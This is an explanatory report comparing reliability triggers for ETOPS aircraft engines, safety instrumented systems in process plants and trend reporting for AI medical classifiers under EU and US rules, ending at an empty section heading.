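The FAA's *Appendix K*, the design standard for extended operations, normally requires the world fleet to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours before approval. This is a small sample for such rare events. By the rule of three, 250,000 hours without a shutdown would show only that the rate is below 0.012 per 1,000 engine-hours. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA noted that rates are usually unstable until a fleet has flown one or two million hours, and advised regulators to concentrate on individual failures until then. Manufacturers can also win approval without a service record, as Boeing did with the 777, by doing extra tests and tracking every problem after the aircraft enters service.

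After approval, the aircraft and engine manufacturers must each report the world fleet's reliability every month, or every quarter if the FAA agrees. Under the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements* (14 CFR 21.4), they must also investigate shutdowns that their own designs caused. To keep the rolling average at or below the limit, they must issue "service information", such as instructions for inspections or repairs, to airlines "as appropriate".

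European regulators objected that if the law set a fixed rate, a manufacturer would be in breach as soon as its fleet exceeded that rate. The FAA replied that the manufacturer would only have to issue information, and that for aircraft approved without a service record, the limit would not apply until the fleet had flown 250,000 engine-hours. Airlines can decide whether to follow the information unless the FAA makes compliance compulsory through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The agency can also use a directive to withdraw a design's approval for extended operations.

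The draft rule included a paragraph on what the FAA would do if the world fleet exceeded its limit. General Electric argued that the paragraph conflicted with existing FAA guidance on what counts as an unsafe shutdown rate. The FAA rejected this but deleted the paragraph because it already had the power to act. As a result, the world-fleet limit has a number, a time window and a responsible party, but no deadline or fixed response once the fleet exceeds it.

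### What airlines must do

The FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (14 CFR 121.374) says an airline must report every unplanned in-flight shutdown within 96 hours, investigate its cause and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. These duties apply even if the airline's shutdown rate is low.

The airline has a second duty if its rolling average shutdown rate exceeds the trigger value of 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02, depending on its permitted diversion time. It must comprehensively review its operations to find common causes and systemic errors. Within 30 days of exceeding the rate, it must send the FAA a report of the investigation and any necessary corrective action. This rule has all five parts of a working trigger. The copy on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates in February 2026, still includes the review requirement.

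Several airlines asked why the limits set for them differed from those for the world fleet. The FAA explained that airlines should already be trying to stay within the world-fleet limits through their normal reliability programmes, and that reaching the higher airline limits means those programmes have failed.

According to the FAA's guidance, the 30-day report is meant to inform the agency promptly about the state of the investigation, so an airline can meet the deadline before it has found the root cause or a permanent fix.

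The guidance also sets a threshold for the auxiliary power unit, a small standby engine that can supply electricity if a main engine's generator stops working. If fewer than 95 percent of in-flight starts succeed over 12 months, the airline should look for common causes. To keep the sample representative, airlines must test each aircraft's unit periodically instead of testing the same few repeatedly. The unit should spend two hours in the cold at altitude before each attempt, as it might before a real emergency.

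### One shutdown in a small fleet

A single shutdown can put a small airline over its trigger value. At a trigger of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one shutdown is enough for any fleet that flies fewer than 50,000 engine-hours a year, or about six twin-engine aircraft flying 10 hours a day. At 0.03 the cut-off is about 33,300 hours, and at 0.05 it is 20,000.

The FAA illustrated the problem using the world-fleet limit of 0.01. A fleet of 100 twins flying 10 hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding this limit. A fleet of 10 accumulates 73,000 hours, so one shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014. It then stays above the limit for a year, until that shutdown drops out of the average.

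The next table uses the same flying hours with the airline trigger of 0.02. Shutdowns are assumed to happen independently at a constant rate, so the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution.

| Aircraft | Shutdowns needed to exceed 0.02 | Chance of exceeding it at a true rate of 0.01 | Chance at a true rate of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | 1 | 31% | 77% |
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 79% |
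| 25 | 4 | 11% | 93% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.8% | over 99% |

The third column shows the false alarm rate, which is also the share of time that a sound fleet would spend above the trigger value. If exceeding that value automatically ended an airline's approval, an airline with five aircraft would be barred from its long routes almost a third of the time, while one with 100 equally reliable aircraft would almost never be. The trigger can also miss an unreliable fleet. An airline with two aircraft and four times the normal shutdown rate would stay below the trigger value more than half the time.

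Airlines can pool data to get a larger sample. The FAA's guidance lets them combine data from similar aircraft with the same type of engine, such as two versions of the Boeing 777. They may also include engines on aircraft that do not fly extended routes, if they maintain those engines to the same standard. But pooling can make a problem in one group of aircraft harder to see.

### Why the response is a review

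Manufacturers and airlines worried that regulators would cancel an airline's approval because of a few shutdowns beyond its control. The FAA answered that it would not revoke an approval "solely because of a high IFSD [in-flight shutdown] rate". It listed four possible reasons for a high rate: the manufacturer has not yet issued a fix, the airline has not applied an existing fix, the airline's own procedures are causing shutdowns, or the airline has been unlucky. Any of these can produce the same rate, so someone has to investigate before the FAA can know whether restricting the airline would make flights safer.

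If more shutdowns follow and the FAA concludes that the airline's corrections are not working, it starts its own investigation. It takes into account that a small fleet may need up to a year to get back below the limit even after a successful repair. If it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem. With a shorter diversion time, the risk is lower and the airline can still fly routes that stay closer to airports.

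The FAA can also require corrective action after a single serious event, even if the airline's rate is below the trigger value. The Air Line Pilots Association had asked how far above that value a rate would have to be before the FAA stepped in, and what would happen then. The final rule sets the rate that requires a review, but no higher rate at which an airline would lose its long routes.

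## Shutdown systems in process plants

In oil, gas and chemical plants, each safety function has its own reliability target, whereas the FAA gives the same trigger value to every airline with the same permitted diversion time. Engineers derive the target from how often the plant could tolerate the accident that the function prevents. The assumptions behind the target determine how many failures call for action.

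A shutdown system in a process plant is a safety instrumented system. A sensor detects a dangerous condition, a logic solver (usually a dedicated computer) decides how to respond, and a final element, typically a valve, carries out the response. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes one that protects a drum through which waste gas passes on its way to a flare. When the pressure in the drum reaches a set point, the system opens a valve so the gas can escape and burn. If the sensor, logic solver or valve fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure.

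### The four safety integrity levels

In this example, the plant can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years. The pressure reaches the set point twice a year, and the mechanical device fails on one demand in 100. The highest acceptable PFD for the instrumented system is therefore given by

2 × PFD × 0.01 = 0.0001, so PFD = 0.005

Two international standards, IEC 61508 for industry in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, divide such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

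| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of 0.005 falls in SIL 2. The middle column applies to functions that face at most one demand a year, and the right-hand column to functions that work continuously. For anything in between, such as the flare valve, IEC 61511 lets the plant use either column. *High/low demand* (Lundteigen and Kvam, 2025) uses the same figures to show that this choice can change the required SIL. The flare function needs only SIL 1 when measured per hour, however many demands it faces, but when measured per demand it needs SIL 2 at two demands a year and SIL 3 at twenty. The tolerable accident rate is the same in both calculations, so a SIL on its own does not show how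 dangerous a process is.

### How the test interval affects reliability

If a shutdown valve has stuck open and nobody has noticed, engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose that such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a proof test every τ hours finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is zero. After *t* hours it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero to λτ just before the next test. A demand can come at any point in the interval, so the PFD is the average height of that line:

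PFD ≈ λτ/2

With λ at 2 per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, which is SIL 2. If field data show that λ is twice as high, the PFD becomes 0.0175, which is SIL 1. Testing every six months brings it back to 0.0088, because the PFD depends only on λ multiplied by the test interval τ.

The failure rate of a complete system is the sum of the rates of its parts. Lundteigen and colleagues use illustrative rates of 1 per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve, or 4.1 in total. With yearly tests, the PFD would be 0.018. To reach 0.005, the plant would have to test every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year. A better logic solver would hardly help, since the valve accounts for almost three-quarters of the failures.

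More testing cannot make up for every shortfall. If the flare system faced 20 demands a year and the plant could tolerate only one accident in 100,000 years, the plant would need 359 tests a year under the formula. That many tests would wear out the equipment, so Lundteigen and colleagues propose that plants also count successful responses to real demands as tests.

The formula also assumes perfect tests. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) point out in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* that a plant cannot start a real fire or gas leak to test its detectors, and that technicians sometimes leave equipment wrongly calibrated after a test. Suppose the yearly test in the example reveals only 90 percent of dangerous failures, and the other 10 percent stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The PFD is then 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088, or about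 0.017, which is SIL 1. More than half of that figure comes from failures that the yearly test cannot reveal.

### Failures with a common cause

Plants often install two valves where one would be enough. If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed *t* hours after a test would be (λ*t*)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. For the valves in the example, that is about 0.0001, almost SIL 4.

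As with aircraft engines, however, a shared cause such as corrosion or faulty maintenance can disable both. The usual model assigns a share β of each component's failures to common causes:

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

The second term soon dominates. Raising β from 5 to 12 percent increases the PFD from 0.0005 to 0.0011, which moves it from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range.

Both values have been standard figures for shutdown valves. The lower one comes from a 2013 handbook. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues proposed the higher one in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), after reviewing about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They also raised β from 5 to 20 percent for fire dampers and from 7 to 15 percent for fire and gas detectors. Earlier values had come mostly from expert judgment and the nuclear industry. The new values are averages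 across installations that varied widely. Some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups and others had a great many, so the team supplied checklists for adjusting β to a particular plant.

### Where the failure rates come from

A new plant has no failure records of its own, so its designers have to borrow a value for λ. The certification company exida states in *Back to basics failure rates* that IEC 61511 requires designers to document and justify the data they use.

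One source of failure rates is the manufacturer. Hauge and Lundteigen expect suppliers to give the data, assumptions and operating conditions behind the rates they state. The plant must also check which failures the supplier has classed as safe, because the same fault in a pressure sensor can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Another source is prior use, meaning a documented record of the same device in similar service.

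Designers can also use databases that pool failures from many plants, such as OREDA and the PDS handbook, which are both common in the offshore industry. The 2021 edition of the *PDS data handbook* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke) gives separate rates for some equipment by size, measuring principle and type of service. These distinctions matter because plant conditions strongly affect how often equipment fails. In OREDA, the upper end of the uncertainty range for a failure rate is typically two to three times the average, according to Hauge and Lundteigen. An error of that size would move the single valve in the example from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

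To allow for this uncertainty, designers can use a rate above the average. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, follows a recommendation in IEC 61508 to choose a value with a 70 percent chance of exceeding the true rate. This is a modest standard of proof. If a group of valves has had no failures in *T* hours, the upper limit on λ is about 1.2/*T* at 70 percent confidence, compared with 3/*T* at 95 percent. Supporting a rate of 2 per million hours at 70 percent confidence takes about 600,000 valve-hours without a failure, or 69 valves for a year. At 95 percent, it takes 171 valves for a year. Valves with a true rate exactly at the limit would have a 30 percent chance of meeting the 70 percent standard.

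Vatn also says that when a manufacturer provides a failure rate without the data behind it, the plant should treat the figure as if it came from two to four observed failures. Under this rule, the lower the claimed rate, the more hours of experience it counts as. A claimed rate of one failure in 10 million hours counts as at least 20 million hours, which a plant with 35 such valves would need 65 years to collect.

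### Useful life and wear-out

A constant failure rate means a valve that has worked for ten years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This is a fair approximation only during a component's useful life. Before that, manufacturing and installation faults cause extra failures, so Hauge and Lundteigen leave a burn-in period out of the data. Afterwards, wear makes failures more frequent. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, the machinery standard IEC 62061 allows designers to claim a useful life of up to 20 years.

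An old average can seriously understate a component's failure rate once wear has set in. Suppose a valve's failure rate grows in proportion to its age and averages 2 per million hours over the first five years. In its sixteenth year the rate is about 12 per million hours. With yearly tests, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 0.054, instead of the 0.0088 calculated from the old average. A database of mostly young valves would not show this increase.

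Engineers can replace the constant failure rate with a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to rise with age. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* credits Jigar with formulas of this kind for safety systems in 2013. To use this approach, engineers need records of each component's age at failure, which are harder to collect than a count of failures. A plant that keeps the constant rate has to replace or overhaul components before they wear out. It should also be careful about testing less often, since a component could reach the end of its useful life between tests.

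### What the standards require in operation

The SIL calculation is a prediction, and IEC 61511 requires plants to check it. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required them to have procedures for comparing the rates of dangerous failures and demands with the rates assumed in the design. It also required them to identify and prevent systematic failures. These need a separate requirement because, according to the standard, engineers usually cannot quantify them. For example, the PFD formula does not cover a programming error that disables the logic solver under certain conditions.

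The 2003 text mentioned corrective action only in a note, which advised plants to consider procedures for cases where failure rates were higher than assumed. A second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), replaced it. Lundteigen and Kvam now say plants have a duty to monitor both rates and make corrections where necessary, for instance by changing the test interval.

*Implementing strategies for follow-up of safety instrumented systems* (Lundteigen, 2008) cites Norwegian rules that require offshore operators to collect performance data and take corrective and preventive action. Norway also requires operators to repair a dangerous failure as soon as they detect it, whatever the failure rate.

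The demand rate matters as much as the failure rate, because doubling the number of demands doubles the number of accidents at the same probability of failure on demand (PFD). ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a plant where demands were more frequent than the designers had assumed. The discrepancy was found only because a safety auditor reran the calculation. By the time a plant is five to ten years old, the people who knew the original assumptions have often moved on.

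No common failure threshold applies to the duty to compare or the duty to correct, so each plant has to work out for itself how many failures are too many.

### Turning a failure rate into a target count

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, worked with the oil industry to develop a method for doing this. Hauge and Lundteigen described it in a 2008 guideline, which SINTEF has updated twice. The latest version is *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen, 2023).

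In the 2008 method, staff first record every failure, including how the component failed, how they found the failure and, if possible, why it happened. The engineer responsible for the safety system then picks out the dangerous undetected failures. For a blowdown valve, which releases gas in an emergency, such a failure might be "does not open on signal within specified time". The engineer checks the quality of the failure reports every three months and counts the failures once a year.

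Next, the plant groups similar components, since a single valve may not fail for decades. For each group, it multiplies the number of components by the failure rate assumed in the design and by the length of the observation period. The result is the expected number of failures, which becomes the target.

| Group | Components | Assumed failures per million hours | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown valves | 98 | 2.9 | 2 per year |
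| Blowdown valves | 35 | 2.9 | 1 per year |
| Circuit breakers | 150 | 0.6 | 2 per two years |
| Gas detectors | 636 | 1.0 | 6 per year |

Some Norwegian companies had instead divided failures by the number of tests and real activations, much as nuclear plants do for diesels. Hauge and Lundteigen advise against using this ratio. A valve tested every two years has twice as long to fail between tests as an equally good valve tested every year, so it shows about twice as many failures per test. The ratio also requires a complete count of activations, whereas the target requires only the number of components and the length of the period, provided each component is tested at least once in that period.

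If the failure count is above the target, the plant should analyse the causes and must consider measures to reduce failures, including more frequent tests. If the count is at or below the target, this is acceptable, but the plant should still consider removing the causes. The guideline sets no deadline for these steps.

The target is a very sensitive trigger. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, shutdown valves that are exactly as reliable as the designers assumed will exceed their target of two in about 45 percent of years. These false alarms are tolerable, as they are with the airlines' trigger values, because the response is an analysis.

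*A new approach for follow-up of safety instrumented systems (SIS)*, a conference presentation by Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), sets a band around the target number of failures, chosen so that a group of components performing as designed would stay inside it at least 70 percent of the time. For 800 smoke detectors with 11 expected failures in two years, the band runs from 8 to 14. A group performing as designed would exceed 14 failures about 16 percent of the time, and a group with twice the assumed failure rate would do so about 96 percent of the time. The band works less well for small groups, and Lundteigen suggests adding data from similar plants.

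### Updating the failure rate

The plant re-estimates the failure rate λ about every three years. If it has enough data, it divides the number of failures by the hours in service. Under the guideline, hours multiplied by failures should exceed 3 million for the data to be enough.

With less data, the plant combines its own record with the design estimate by Bayesian updating. It needs the design rate λ and a more pessimistic value λ_c, which is normally twice as high. These determine how much weight the design estimate gets:

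α = λ / (λ_c − λ)², γ = αλ

The design estimate then counts as γ failures in α hours. If the plant has since seen *x* failures in *T* hours, the new rate is

(γ + *x*) / (α + *T*)

For the 35 blowdown valves, α is about 345,000 hours and γ is 1. In three years the valves accumulate 920,000 hours. If one valve fails in that time, the new estimate is 1 + 1 = 2 failures in 345,000 + 920,000 = 1,265,000 hours, or 1.6 per million hours. The plant's data alone would have given a rate of 1.1, and the design assumed 2.9.

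Hauge and Lundteigen never let λ_c fall below 0.5 failures per million hours, which limits the weight of very optimistic design estimates. If the designers assumed one failure in 100 million hours and λ_c were twice that rate, the plant would need more than 10,000 years of combined service before its own data carried as much weight as the design estimate. With the minimum λ_c, it would need about 42,000 hours.

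### Changing the test interval

The plant can now adjust its tests to the new rate. A simple version of the method has two rules, both using a 90 percent confidence interval based on the plant's own data:

- If the measured rate is more than twice the design rate, and the whole confidence interval is above the design rate, the plant must halve the test interval.
- If the measured rate is less than half the design rate, and the whole confidence interval is below the design rate, the plant may consider doubling the test interval.

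In the smoke detector example, two detectors failed instead of the expected 11. The measured failure rate was 0.14 per million hours (confidence interval 0.025 to 0.45), compared with a design rate of 0.8. The plant could therefore consider testing the detectors half as often.

A more flexible version multiplies the old interval by the ratio of the design rate to the updated rate. The plant then rounds the result towards the old interval, to 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months. For the blowdown valves with one failure, the 12-month interval becomes 22 months, which rounds down to 18. A full doubling or halving must also pass the confidence test above, and no interval may exceed 36 months, the longest time between planned shutdowns on Norwegian installations.

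The method requires the same standard of evidence for shortening a test interval as for lengthening it, so both changes come slowly. For the blowdown valves, halving the interval becomes compulsory only after seven failures in three years. If the true failure rate had doubled, the chance of reaching seven would be only about 29 percent. The flexible version shortens the interval to nine months after four failures. That would happen 78 percent of the time if the rate had doubled, but also 28 percent of the time if it had not changed. Lundteigen acknowledged that the procedure might shorten intervals too late.

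The halving rule also does not account for how close a system is to the edge of its SIL band. In the earlier example, the valve has a PFD of 0.0088, so a 14 percent rise in λ would move it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A revised procedure, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), includes an option to compare the measured PFD directly with the PFD the design allows.

The 2008 method is also slow to detect a rise in failures, because it adds up all failures since the plant opened unless the equipment has changed. If a group performs as designed for ten years and then starts failing three times as often, its average takes another ten years to reach twice the design rate. The diesel researchers designed their resetting count to avoid this kind of delay. Vatn multiplies the weight of the old data by 0.9 at each update, but about half of that weight remains after 20 years.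 The 2020 procedure divides the record into periods.

Even when the failure data support changing how often a component is tested, Hauge and Lundteigen require plants to check the circumstances, above all whether the failures have a systematic cause. If several sensors failed because a technician repeated the same calibration error, or several valves failed because of sand in the gas, the plant should remove the cause instead of testing more often. Vatn (2006) went further and allowed plants to discount past failures whose root cause they believed they had eliminated. This avoids penalising a plant for problems it has fixed, but a plant that is too confident in a repair could underestimate its failure rate.

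### Uneven and badly classified records

All these calculations depend on staff recording failures correctly, which they often did not do. In their 2008 conference presentation, Hauge and Lundteigen reported a survey of follow-up practice in the oil and gas industry. The quality of field data varied because companies lacked adequate procedures for reporting and collecting it, and companies did not always classify failures according to the IEC standards. They also had no consistent way to update failure rates or adjust test intervals.

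Poor records tend to make equipment look safer than it is. If the smoke detectors were failing twice as often as assumed but staff recorded half of the dangerous failures as safe, the count would match the assumption. If staff missed most failures, the plant might conclude that it could test less often. The confidence interval does not correct for this, because it allows for chance but not for missing reports.

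SINTEF responded with a separate guideline on failure records, *Guideline, Standardised failure reporting and classification of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) failures* (Hauge, Håbrekke and Lundteigen, 2019). It also led a project to automate the work, which ended in 2023 with a set of open specifications, according to SINTEF's *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*. *Industry 4.0 for the Process Industry* (2023) still described collecting failure data and recalculating reliability as manual and labour-intensive.

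## AI medical devices and the duty to report trends

The operator of a process plant works out how many failures to expect and compares the actual count with that target. The EU requires medical device manufacturers to do something similar, and also to tell a regulator when failures become more frequent. Some of these devices are AI classifiers that look for disease in scans, photographs or laboratory samples. For such a classifier, a demand is a patient who has the disease, and a miss is such a patient whom it reports as healthy.

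### What Article 88 requires

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or of side effects they expect. Serious incidents normally need individual reports, however rare they are. If a manufacturer leaves an incident to trend reporting, it must explain why, and under Article 87 a national authority that disagrees can demand an individual report and follow-up action.

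The manufacturer sets most of the threshold. It states how often it expects each kind of incident in its technical documentation, the file showing how the device meets the law. It gives the statistical method and the observation period in its surveillance plan.

A significant increase must be reported only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks, and if the resulting risks are, or are likely to become, unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. Article 88 sets no deadline in days for the report.

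The EU has a parallel regulation for tests on samples such as blood and urine. According to *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the MDCG, the group of national regulators, this regulation also covers significant increases in erroneous results compared with the device's stated performance. In one of the draft's examples, a urine test starts to give more false negatives, which delays the diagnosis of early kidney disease. The rule is therefore close to a threshold on the miss rate.

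### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that looks for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. If the software misses the disease in a patient, the next yearly screening will usually find it before it does lasting harm, so a single miss is normally not a serious incident.

The company's technical documentation gives a miss rate of 5 percent. Each quarter, specialists at partner clinics examine patients without seeing the software's results, and stop once they have confirmed the disease in 200 people. The company then counts how many of the 200 its software missed, and expects 10 at the stated rate.

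The surveillance plan specifies a one-sided binomial test at the 5 percent level. An increase is significant if a count at least that high would occur less than 5 percent of the time at the stated miss rate. The chance of *k* or more misses is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(200, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(200 − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 200

This comes to 7.8 percent for 15 misses and 4.4 percent for 16, so the threshold is 16. The next table shows what happens if the company makes other choices.

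| Stated miss rate | Significance level | Threshold (misses in 200) | Chance of reaching it at the stated rate | Chance of reaching it if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |
| 5% | 1% | 19 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 8% | 5% | 24 | 3.1% | 20% |

The stated miss rate matters most. A company that states a rate of 8 percent instead of 5 percent has a less impressive product to sell, but it will probably not have to investigate even if the actual rate is 10 percent.

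The stricter significance level is better justified because the company repeats the test every quarter. At the 5 percent level, software that performs exactly as stated would have about a 30 percent chance of reaching the threshold at least once in two years. At the 1 percent level, the chance would be about 5 percent.

A longer window can hide a recent decline in performance, as it does for diesels and aircraft engines. With one test a year on 800 patients, the threshold would be 51 misses. If the miss rate doubled at the start of the last quarter, the yearly test would detect the change less than half the time.

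MDCG points manufacturers to an ISO technical report and an older international guide for suitable methods, but lets them choose the method. It wants them to count incidents worldwide, which gives smaller manufacturers a larger sample.

### From the threshold to a report

Under the MDCG draft, a company that records the sixteenth miss should complete a preliminary analysis before it reports. The analysis covers the possible cause and whether the risk is unacceptable. If the company decides that the risk is still acceptable, it does not have to report. In cleanroom terms, 16 misses is therefore closer to an alert level than to a trigger value.

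If the company reports, it chooses the remedy, such as new training for users, a design change or a correction to devices already in use. Under the draft, the remedy should bring incidents back below the threshold. The authority can make its own assessment and order further measures.

The choice of denominator can hide a decline in the software's accuracy. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, draft guidance on what a report should contain, offers manufacturers several denominators, including devices sold and tests performed. Suppose the clinics screen 4,000 people a quarter, of whom 200 have the disease, and the software misses 10 of them. The clinics then start inviting people at lower risk, so only 100 of the 4,000 have the disease, while the share of cases missed doubles from 5 to 10 percent. The software still misses 10 people in 4,000 tests, so if the company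 divides by tests performed, it sees no trend.

The same guidance calls for figures from two periods before the one in which the company detected the trend, so the authority can see whether the increase was sudden. A company that takes no corrective action must justify this. It must also describe any changes to its thresholds that result from the investigation. A company could therefore respond to a trend partly by raising its threshold, although the authority would see the change.

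The Commission has proposed to narrow the company's discretion. Its reform of the regulation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, would remove the condition that the risk must be unacceptable, and manufacturers would have to report a significant increase if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. But they would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. The committee also wants to remove requirements that overlap with the EU AI Act, which covers some of the same devices. The full Parliament was expected to vote later that month, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Parliament must then negotiate the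 final text with the Council.

### American reports and change control plans

US rules require manufacturers to report individual events. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. The deadline falls to five working days if the manufacturer learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rule lists trend analysis as one way of learning this but sets no rate at which a trend requires action.

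A second rule, 21 CFR Part 806, covers repairs and recalls. If a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must normally report this within ten working days of starting. This duty begins only after the company has decided to act.

Neither rule works well for a classifier whose misses look like ordinary results. A doctor who finds a tumour may not know that software examined an earlier scan and classified it as healthy, so the manufacturer may never learn of the miss.

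In 2022, Congress created the predetermined change control plan for updates to AI devices. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can make the changes described in an approved plan without applying again. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes performance limits that each new version must meet before release.

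For the eye software, a plan might allow the company to retrain the classifier on photographs from new cameras if the new version misses no more than 10 of 200 diseased eyes in a test set. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms.

A bad version can meet such a limit by luck. A version with a true miss rate of 7 percent would meet it about 17 percent of the time. If the company trained six such versions and tested each on fresh photographs, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 66 percent. If the company reused the same photographs, developers could gradually fit the software to the test. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and set when the company must replace the test photographs.

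The more important gap is that these limits apply only to new versions. If the version already in use starts to miss 10 percent of patients, the company has not breached them. The 2022 law allows the FDA to require notification if a device does not function as intended under its plan, so the agency could add a duty to report such failures to individual plans. The EU reform would introduce similar plans, agreed between the manufacturer and its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device.

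### What followed the FDA's request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure AI devices in use. It noted that many of these devices undergo mainly retrospective or fixed-benchmark tests, which do not predict how the devices will behave when conditions change. It also asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how people define and respond to a decline in performance. FDA stated that the request was not guidance, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

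The FDA (2026) followed in August with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. This paper is not guidance either, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor both their own software and the device's underlying general-purpose model, which another company may control and change.

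The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would be risky without a rule specifying which monitoring results oblige the manufacturer to act. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

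The FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November 2026 without giving a timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He advised hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to intervene when it goes wrong. He also doubted that human review offers much protection if a clinician only glances at the image and nobody checks how often reviewers catch errors.

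### Drift as the counterpart to wear

Unlike a valve, which wears out because its material changes, a classifier can become less accurate while its parameters stay the same, because its surroundings change. The FDA lists changes in clinical practice, patients, input data and hospital infrastructure among the causes of this drift. For example, a new camera may produce sharper photographs than those in the training data, or a clinic may start to treat younger patients.

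Wear usually depends on age and affects each valve at a different time. Drift in a classifier can begin overnight, when a hospital replaces its scanners, and affects every patient scanned on the new machines. It can reverse if the old conditions return. A manufacturer therefore cannot set a classifier's useful life in years and replace it before that period ends.

The easiest way to look for drift is to monitor the classifier's inputs and outputs, because this requires no diagnoses. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Around the start of the pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43 percent although the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients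 who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

A test on the alert rate would have detected this change easily, but it could not have shown the cause. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. COVID-19 can also resemble sepsis, which would produce false alarms. A classifier can also get worse without any change in its alert rate, if it starts to miss some patients and wrongly flag an equal number of others.

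Researchers need to know who had the disease to measure how many cases a model misses. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the same model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used medical records to identify 2,552 stays with sepsis among 38,455 at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It sent alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

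The model also ranked patients less accurately than its developer, Epic, had reported. Given one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, it scored the sepsis stay higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's figures. This does not prove drift, since the model may have performed at this level in Michigan from the first day. A trend test compares a device with its baseline, so if the baseline comes from easier patients, the test may show a decline when the device's performance has not changed. The FDA had not cleared the model as a medical device, so these studies do not show how well the agency's rules work.

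Good baselines are scarce even for FDA-cleared devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

### Delayed and missing diagnoses

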